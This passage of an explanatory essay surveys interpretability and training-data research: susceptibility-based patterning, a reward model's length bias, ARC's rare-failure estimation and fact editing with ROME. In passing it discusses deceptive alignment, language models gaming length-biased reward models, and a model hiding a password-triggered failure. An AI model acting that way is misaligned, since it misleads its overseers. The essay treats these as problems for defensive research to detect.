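Finding such data requires knowing how a network's internal structure responds to each training example. The susceptibility χ measures this response using a number φ that describes some property of the network, such as how much the loss rises when one component's weights vary. φ is averaged over the posterior near the trained weights, and χ is the rate at which this average changes as one example gets more weight in training.

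Retraining the network once for every example would cost far too much, but a formula from statistical physics avoids this:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here ℓ is the loss on the example, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Researchers add noise to gradient descent so that the weights vary around their trained values, and they record φ and the losses as they do. If φ tends to be low when the network does unusually well on an example, giving that example more weight in training should lower φ.

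The susceptibilities form a matrix, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each example. For a small change dh in the examples' weights, the averages change by dμ = χ dh. Patterning inverts this relation:

dh = χ† dμ

The developer specifies the desired change dμ, and the pseudo-inverse χ† gives the smallest reweighting that produces it, or comes as close as possible.

Suppose adding one unit of weight to group A of the training examples raises the LLC of an unwanted solution by 3 and that of the wanted solution by 1. Adding one unit to group B raises them by 1 and 2, respectively. A developer who wants to raise the unwanted solution's LLC by 5 and leave the other unchanged can add two units of weight to A and remove one from B, since this changes the LLCs by 2×3 − 1 = 5 and 2×1 − 2 = 0. In practice there are thousands of examples and only a few quantities to control, so many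 reweightings would work, and the formula gives the smallest.

### Growing and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit, which a language model uses to continue repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text and "the" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". It consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Heads in an early layer link each token to the one before it, and heads in a later layer use those links to find where the current token appeared earlier and copy the token that followed it.

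Wang and Murfet used a model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads, and measured each head's susceptibility to each token in a large sample of text. Earlier research had shown that the second-strongest pattern in these susceptibilities connects repeated phrases with the induction circuit. The patterning equation therefore implies that a developer should reweight tokens according to how strongly they show this pattern. Wang and Murfet trained four new models at each of four settings, in which the tokens that showed the pattern most strongly counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual.

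When those tokens were given zero weight in training, induction heads almost never formed. When their weight was doubled or quadrupled, the circuit formed earlier and had a stronger effect. Models trained with quadruple weight often had three induction heads, whereas ordinary models had one or sometimes two. All three changes in weight raised the loss on ordinary text in the runs that Wang and Murfet compared, and suppressing the circuit also altered how the models responded to word endings and numbers.

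The experiment shows that susceptibilities can link a pattern in the data to the circuit that develops from it, and that changing the pattern changes the circuit in the expected direction. But it isn't surprising that a model learns less about repeated phrases when training doesn't reward it for predicting them, and a text search could find such phrases. The measurements also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

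### Two rules for matching brackets

Controlling which of two rules a network learns is a harder test. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correct or incorrect. In a correct sequence such as "(())", every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket. A network could learn to check this nesting, or it could just check whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The two rules disagree on sequences such as "))((", but the 200,000 training sequences included none of those, so both rules fit the training data perfectly.

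Earlier researchers had found that some networks learn to check nesting and others learn to count brackets, depending partly on their random starting weights. Wang and Murfet took three networks that checked nesting and three that mostly counted, and measured how each of 1,024 training sequences affected the LLC of the two kinds of solution. The sequences that raised the LLC of nesting most, relative to that of counting, were mostly sequences that were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Those with the opposite effect included sequences that had two more brackets of one kind than the other and whose closing brackets tended to come too early.

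Wang and Murfet generated more sequences of each type, replaced some of the original incorrect sequences with them, and trained 100 networks on each dataset. They then tested the networks on sequences like "))((". Networks that check nesting reject these sequences, but networks that count parentheses accept them.

| Training data | Average share of test sequences correctly rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
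| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" sequences in the training data, all 100 networks learned to count, even though both rules give the same answer on every added sequence. These sequences raised the LLC of nesting, as the theory predicted, and hardly changed the LLC of counting.

The other dataset also shifted the networks in the intended direction, but this time the theory was wrong about the mechanism. Wang and Murfet designed the dataset to raise the LLC of counting. Instead, the LLC fell for both rules, and fell much more for nesting. They suspect that the change was too large for an equation that assumes tiny changes.

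To tell which networks had learned which rule, the researchers also needed the sequences that the training data left out, which developers usually lack. A developer who has those sequences can label them as incorrect and add them to the training data, as with the jam rides. To use the method in this form against deceptive alignment, developers would need an example of each kind of model and a test that tells them apart.

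### A reward model that liked long answers

The method becomes more practical if a developer can specify the target through a benchmark. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) tests this on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and its loss is low when it gives that answer a clearly higher score. In open datasets of such pairs, the longer answer is marked as better 56% to 63% of the time. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length, and language models trained on their scores learn to write longer answers to score higher.

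Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 such pairs from a dataset called Skywork. They measured its bias with RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer is written in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style on the Hard split.

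The researchers measured how each training pair affected the loss on the three splits. Their target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. It may seem odd to ask for worse results on Easy, but a model that ignores style should lose the help that style gives it there. They also tried a finer target that treated five subject areas separately, which makes 15 quantities instead of three. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over five training runs:

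| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterned, 3 quantities | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Change | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Patterned, 15 quantities | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Change | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

With the simpler target, the accuracy gap between the Easy and Hard splits shrank from 45 points to 17. In chat the gap disappeared, with both splits at about 66%, and in code it did not change. The intervention removed much of the model's style bias but did not make it a better judge of content. Accuracy fell slightly on the Normal split, where style gives no clue, and losses on Easy offset almost all of the gains on Hard.

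The theory determined which pairs should gain or lose weight, but Wang and colleagues chose the size of the changes by trial and error, testing several targets and strengths. They acknowledge that the changes were far too large for the linear approximation to guarantee anything. At the chosen strength, 5.3% of the pairs received a negative weight. Ordinary training cannot use negative weights, so they swapped the labels on those pairs and trained the model to prefer the answer originally marked as worse.

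### Tracing a side effect

Some of those swaps lowered accuracy on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, which a model should answer. On the Easy split of these questions in RM-Bench, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the reweighting had made the model favor short refusals over long, helpful answers. In the training data, they found 2,112 pairs in which the worse answer was a refusal and the better one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had swapped labels. Their length explained about 60% of the difference in weight. When the researchers reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained, accuracy recovered to 83.0% and the gain on the Hard split remained, at 14.6 points.

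This is good evidence for one advantage of patterning, which is that each change applies to a particular training example, so researchers can form a hypothesis about a side effect, find the responsible data and check by retraining. But they had to notice the failure first, and they did because RM-Bench has a category for it.

### The same benchmark on both sides

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set their targets and to measure most of their success. They didn't train directly on its answers, but they chose the training weights to change the losses on its 1,327 prompts, so improvement on those prompts is weaker evidence than improvement on new ones. RewardBench 2 has separate prompts, but the researchers looked at its results when choosing targets and strengths, so it wasn't a fully independent test either. RewardBench 2 scores fell with both targets. The finer target raised the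 overall RM-Bench score but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, as one would expect if it had partly fitted the peculiarities of RM-Bench.

A simpler method might also do as well. Wang and colleagues tested one alternative, which reduced a pair's weight according to how much longer the better answer was than the worse one. It raised accuracy on Hard by 30 points but lowered it by 41 on Easy and by 9.4 on RewardBench 2. However, they ran it only once, at a strength that greatly overshot the target. They note that a weaker version might reach a better compromise, so the test rules out only this crude correction for length.

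The closest published alternative to patterning is SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders to find formatting features inside a reward model, then suppresses those features while the model runs. Its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points in its main experiments and 13.2 when it used examples from RM-Bench to find the features. The 13.2 figure is the fairer comparison because patterning also used RM-Bench. The two methods were tested on different reward models, so a one-point difference means little. In the run with the 10.3-point gain, SteerRM lost only 5.5 points on Easy and gained 1.6 overall. It also needs no retraining, whereas computing the susceptibilities for the 9B model took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips.

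Developers would need to calculate weights less often if they could reuse them across models. Wang and colleagues trained other models with the weights they had calculated for Gemma 2 9B, and accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points for the 2B version and 13.6 for the 27B version. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, it rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. SteerRM gained 9.2 points on a reward model built from that Llama model. Patterning weights seem to capture something about the data that applies to related models but not to all models.

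Training on much more and better data improves results more than either method does. Another group used people and AI models to select 26 million preference pairs. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on these pairs scored 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard. Patterning is more attractive when new data are expensive, and developers can combine it with more and better data.

### A prediction checked by retraining

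In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to predict learning speed. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on grids of 16 by 16 sites. Each site was occupied with probability h, and they kept only grids in which a chain of occupied sites connected the bottom to the top. The model predicts the sites one at a time, so it has to learn which ones must be occupied to complete a chain.

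The susceptibilities at those critical sites suggested that the model would learn about chains more easily from grids with a smaller h. The researchers then retrained it on datasets with more sparse grids or more dense ones. As predicted, the models trained on more sparse grids learned to generate connected chains faster, and those trained on more dense grids learned more slowly. This tests the theory better than the reward model does, because the prediction concerned a separate measure of success. But the prediction was only about which dataset would work better, not by how much. The result also isn't independent confirmation, since Hitchcock has joined Resolution, the organisation where Wang, Donoway and Murfet work.

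### What singular learning theory leaves unexplained

Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well. His main point is that a function with a low LLC need not be simple. The LLC depends on how a model's weights encode its functions, and one can build a model in which the more complicated of two functions has the lower LLC.

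λ depends on how a network's parameters encode its functions. Suppose the right charge per minute in the taxi network is zero and the loss near that solution is v², which gives λ = 1/2. If we replace v with t³ and train t instead, the network can express exactly the same functions, but the loss becomes t⁶ and λ falls to 1/6. A theorem that holds for every such encoding cannot explain why the encodings in real networks lead to good generalisation. Skalse thinks they do because simple functions correspond to far more parameter settings than complicated ones. He argues that once we assume this, we no longer need SLT.

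The first commenter on his post questioned his example, a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials, but accepted that examples of this kind exist. The commenter explained that the LLC measures how hard a function is to represent within a particular model, and was never meant to measure the function's complexity in the abstract. In the later discussion, Murfet agreed that SLT did not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well.

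Skalse is right about what the theory explains, but patterning depends less on that explanation. Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of the two bracket rules in actual networks rather than assuming that the rule people find simpler would have the lower LLC. Skalse's criticism does mean that a developer can't tell from the theory alone whether training will favor an intended solution over a shortcut, so someone has to measure the LLCs of both.

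### Limits that real networks may never reach

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the Bayesian picture but doubts that the formula with λ ln n describes real networks. The formula is exact only as the amount of data grows without limit while the network stays the same size. For a network with many parameters, he writes, the number of examples needed for a guarantee could grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He therefore calls the argument that SLT is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

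A tiny change to the loss can also change λ at the theory's special points. A loss of v⁴ has λ = 1/4. If a tiny imperfection adds 0.000001v², the minimum becomes an ordinary bowl and the theorem gives λ = 1/2. But the added term matters only when the loss is within about a trillionth of its minimum, which takes at least about a trillion examples. With a million examples, the network would still behave as if λ were 1/4.

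Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks SLT fails. In the first, a network learns to add numbers as on a clock face. Another theory accurately predicts the network's free energy by treating its neurons as many random draws from one distribution, without relying on the neighbourhood of any single special point. In the second, a network approximates a matrix as a product of two others. SLT would treat the matrix's weakest components as exactly zero, but in real networks they fade gradually, and SLT then fails to predict even how fast the free energy grows.

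Vaintrob nevertheless admires the work on susceptibilities, though he says it isn't properly SLT because it relies on standard links between statistical physics and Bayesian learning and never assumes that a singular point controls the result. That seems right for the patterning equation, since the covariance formula holds for any smooth posterior, whether or not the loss is singular. If he is correct, patterning can still work, but its success is weak evidence for the theory that inspired it. The bracket experiment depends more on SLT, since Wang and Murfet used the LLC to predict which rule would win.

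### From the posterior to gradient descent

Applying these calculations to networks trained by gradient descent relies on a link between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. *Patterning* calls this link a hypothesis, with some theoretical and experimental support but no proof. Skalse doesn't share this worry, because he considers the two similar enough in practice. Hitchcock and colleagues describe a more modest approach, which treats the neighbourhood of a trained network's weights as its own small Bayesian model, so that researchers can study that neighbourhood without claiming that training chose it in a Bayesian way.

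This is enough to measure susceptibilities, though the measurements have problems too. Wang and colleagues say they can't determine from theory how closely their noisy sampling matches the true posterior. For the 9B model, they relied on four sampling runs with 100 draws each.

Predicting which of two distant solutions training will reach takes a stronger assumption, that gradient descent chooses between them as Bayesian inference would. The bracket networks give a reason to doubt it. Both rules fit the 200,000 original sequences perfectly. If their LLCs differed by 1, the posterior odds would be roughly 200,000 to one in favor of the rule with the lower LLC, and nearly every network should have learned that rule. But networks trained on the same data learned different rules, depending on their starting weights and the order of the examples. Unless the two LLCs were almost equal, gradient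 descent was not choosing between the rules as Bayesian inference would. The LLC may still indicate which rule a change in the data will favor, but a developer has to train the networks to find out how many will learn it, as Wang and Murfet did.

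## Small networks explained completely, and what can be proved about them

Wang and Murfet had to use test sequences that were not in the training data to tell which bracket rule each network had learned, because they could not read the rule from the network's weights. Researchers have come close to reading such rules from the weights of a few very small networks, so we can ask how useful a complete explanation is.

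### A network that adds on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7 modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

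The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on unseen pairs, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

When Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained weights, they found that the network adds angles. It places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is how many times the 113 numbers go round the circle. It then combines the cosines and sines of the two angles by the usual identities:

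cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each step is 51.4°, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The point with that cosine and sine lies at 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle. These are the scores for all seven answers, with a second frequency added:

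| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because both waves peak only at 2. Extra frequencies matter more with 113 possible answers, where a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

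Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the network. When they deleted everything from the scores except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so what they deleted was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

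### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to find out what had happened before the jump, by measuring the loss earlier in training in two new ways. Restricted loss uses only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the general method develops. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and is measured on the training pairs, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

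For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit for adding angles formed, although the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, when weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok.

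An ability can therefore develop for thousands of steps before any ordinary test detects it. The evidence is clearer here than for benchmark scores that jump with scale, because the researchers know what was developing. But they knew which frequencies to track only because they had analysed the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when such a jump will happen. The explanation allowed a kind of control, since deleting the unused frequencies improved the network. It added little to prediction, because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs in moments.

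### Other networks, other circuits

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports, in its review of later work, that changing the training hyperparameters can lead a network to compute the same sums by a qualitatively different mechanism. Networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than the transformers did. Other researchers proved that a solution of this kind maximises the margin, which suggests why training would find it. The paper looks for one abstract algorithm behind all these variants.

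Some of the findings carried over to other networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the trigonometric method is specific to modular addition and proposes a more general version for other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that even modular multiplication needs a different measure of progress from addition. A complete explanation of one network is a good source of guesses about another, but researchers have to check those guesses each time.

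### Turning an explanation into a proof

Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation by experiment. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by using an explanation to prove that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

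In these networks, an attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the largest number is 50 and the next is 47, 50 gets about 41 times as much weight as 47.

A proof here consists of a program that computes a number from the weights, along with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. One can always prove the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million sequences, but this becomes impossible for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of the explanation. These are averages over the 151 networks:

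| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on the network's parts combining in a simple way. For example, the network must be right on the input 12, 47, 50, 30 if it is right on every simpler sequence that ends in 30, has 50 as its largest number and includes at most one of 12 and 47. The third proof uses the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. It treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and uses the worst case for that group.

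The last two rows show how much a better explanation improves the guarantee when the amount of computation stays about the same. Gross and colleagues knew that some parts of the network barely vary with certain inputs. They doubled the guarantee by replacing those parts with their average plus a small error. They also found that proofs approximating attention by size alone gave better guarantees for networks where that approximation was more accurate. Researchers can therefore also use a proof to measure how good an explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends doing so, citing later applications by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

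The proofs are a poor way to measure how accurate these networks are. Testing a network on ten thousand random sequences would determine its accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points, with high confidence. A proof offers certainty and covers inputs that nobody has run, but a guarantee of 70% accuracy would not satisfy anyone who had to rely on a network that is right 99.92% of the time.

### Small errors that add up

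The guarantees get so loose because every explanation leaves something out, and a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is missing. Small errors with random signs mostly cancel, like the terms in a wide layer's sums before training. A hundred such errors of equal size typically add up to about ten times a single error, but in the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 100 times. The worst case is therefore ten times the typical one after one layer, and 10,000 times after four if the same thing happens at every layer.

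Gross and colleagues ran into this in a network with only one layer. They found good approximations of each matrix that produces its attention pattern, but the worst-case error of the combined approximations was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. If they are right, better interpretability would not fix the problem. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens.

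### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is developing arguments of that kind. Its approach comes from a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. It starts by assuming that quantities are independent, then revises the estimate whenever the network's structure gives a reason to. The result is a best guess that a later argument can overturn.

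ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a program flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are known from the model's structure to be independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. But if the conditions always occurred together and nobody had noticed, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

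ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and doesn't assume that tested inputs represent the rest. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that an algorithm can use to estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same computation. ARC's programme differs from almost all other work on interpretability in that it does not expect people to understand these explanations, which might be as incomprehensible as the weights.

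The practical aim is to train models to avoid very rare failures. A failure that happens on one in a billion inputs may never occur during ordinary training, in which case training cannot teach the model to avoid it. If developers could estimate the failure's probability from the model's weights, they could train the model to lower that probability without seeing the failure happen. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that good estimates of this kind for frontier models should make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during training, even in a model that behaves well on every training input.

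### Random networks with 330,000 weights

ARC's best results so far concern networks before training, when their weights are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain layered networks whose inputs follow a bell curve. Each hidden unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

For a single unit of this kind with a standard bell-curve input, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would give a typical error of 0.006. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input again roughly follows a bell curve. The algorithm calculates that curve's mean and spread from the weights, then continues layer by layer. It also tracks cumulants, numbers that describe how several units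 vary together and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation but gives smaller errors if the network is wide enough.

In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four (about 330,000 weights). With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code.

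The advantage grew for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output unit's input would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. That many samples are useless for estimating probabilities well below 1 in 5,700. The new method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried down to nearly 1 in 57 million. They also trained a very small network on such estimates, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

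Depth remains a problem even with random weights. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest order of cumulant. Going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would raise that limit 512-fold for K = 3. In 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on the algorithm. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the contest will offer at least $100,000 in prizes. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256. In *predicting a network without running*, the participant jamesrahenry writes that sampling was still the best approach for these networks. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, another participant, skye_nygaard (2026), reports scoring 4.2 times better than plain sampling by running the network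 on a fixed set of well-spread inputs that did not depend on its weights. These are participants' own accounts, but neither suggests that reading the weights had beaten running the network at that depth.

### A trained network with 432 weights

Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has focused on one family, whose networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

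| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

ARC calculated from the smallest network's weights that the network should fail on about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate this. For the next network, ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and it used what it had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. The hand-built version makes far fewer mistakes than the original, so this is a good example of how understanding a network can help people control its behavior.

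In the network with 432 parameters, ARC found units that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest when one number is left out. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other units are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to units in the hand-built version. ARC has no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and it would regard one as a major breakthrough.

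The limit of 32 is far below the modular addition network's more than 200,000 weights because the two groups mean different things by a full explanation. Nanda and colleagues identified the algorithm and confirmed it by running and altering the network. ARC requires an explanation to account for the network's accuracy, including its mistakes, with as few surprising facts as it took to select the network. An explanation can meet the first standard without showing how often the network fails, which is the main question for a rare dangerous output.

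Training makes estimation harder because it builds specific structure. In a random network, ARC can start from bell curves and correct for the simplest deviations. In a trained network, a particular combination of many units may matter more than all the simple deviations together, and the algorithm needs information about which combinations to include.

### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), from the same research programme, tackles a narrower problem directly in language models: estimating how often a particular token will be the model's top choice for the next token when prompts come from a specified distribution. Sampling random prompts alone cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because in both cases usually none of the sampled prompts will make that token the top choice.

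Importance sampling worked best. It draws prompts that favour the token more often than they would naturally occur, then gives each hit proportionally less weight. If researchers draw one kind of prompt 1,000 times too often, each hit from that kind counts as a thousandth of a hit. Methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations did less well, but the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that they still beat naive sampling.

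*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If there are nine steps, and each has a one-in-ten chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, but each step can be estimated from a modest number of samples. The paper also proposes a scoring rule for comparing methods, because an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste an auditor's time.

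These methods work on real language models because they need little or no knowledge of the model's internals. They still deal with only a single token, which is far simpler to define than a harmful act. Methods that approach a rare event through easier cases work only if such cases exist. If a model behaved perfectly until it was given one exact password, there would be no intermediate cases to use.

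### Effort or principle

Researchers lack a method for explaining even the network with 432 parameters, so size alone does not explain the gap between these networks and language models. Anyone can run that network billions of times on an ordinary computer, and several ARC researchers have worked on such models, but more computing power would not produce the missing explanation.

Part of the obstacle to proofs seems fundamental. If there is no short explanation for why errors cancel, no short proof can rely on their cancelling, however well people understand the rest of the network. General results on the difficulty of verifying networks support this view. Automation could reduce the manual work that Nanda and colleagues describe, but it would not remove this obstacle.

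Whether estimates face a similar barrier depends on whether ARC's conjecture is true. Wu and colleagues call it bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The cases ARC has confirmed involve random objects, including the satisfiability problems and matrices in its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. They are weak evidence about trained networks, whose weights are not random. The methods also need a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the text people will type.

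ARC plans to build the explanation during training, updating it each time the weights change. If this took as much computation as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. When ARC set out the plan in 2025, it had made substantial progress on a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained, but had not yet solved that case.

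## Finding a mechanism inside a language model and using it to change behaviour

Nobody can explain a whole language model the way Nanda and colleagues explained a network that does modular addition. But an engineer who wants to change one behaviour may need to find and alter only the part of the model that produces it. Some of the most careful tests of this idea use simple facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

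### Tracing a fact through the layers

A transformer's activations form a grid, with a column for each token of the prompt and a row for each layer. In every layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to a token's activations, and a small network called an MLP adds the result of processing that token's own activations. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examines which parts of this grid matter when GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

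Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the model will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

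If restoring an activation brings back the answer "Seattle", that activation carries information about the fact. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, which contributed up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has memorised about a subject when it processes the last token of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

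### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

They tested this account by rewriting facts, with a method called rank-one model editing (ROME). It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory. The memory receives a key k, a list of numbers that stands for the subject, and returns a value Wk, which holds what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change the matrix so that k returns v:

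new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes which keys occur in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. It protects other facts. When the model looks up another subject with key q, its value changes by the same v − Wk, multiplied by

(kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose the Space Needle's key is k = (1, 0) and the other subject's key is q = (0.6, 0.8). Without C, the multiplier would be 0.6, so the edit would change the layer's output for the other subject by 0.6 times as much as for the Space Needle. If C contains just these two keys, C⁻¹k = (1, −0.75) and the multiplier is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the output for the other subject doesn't change. A real layer handles far more subjects than it has dimensions, so the edit can't leave all the others unchanged, but the formula keeps the total squared disturbance as small as possible.

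Meng and colleagues tried 7,500 such edits on GPT-2 XL, each replacing a true statement with a false one. The first two columns below show the percentage of prompts for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which it still gave the true answer the higher probability.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
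|---|---|---|---|
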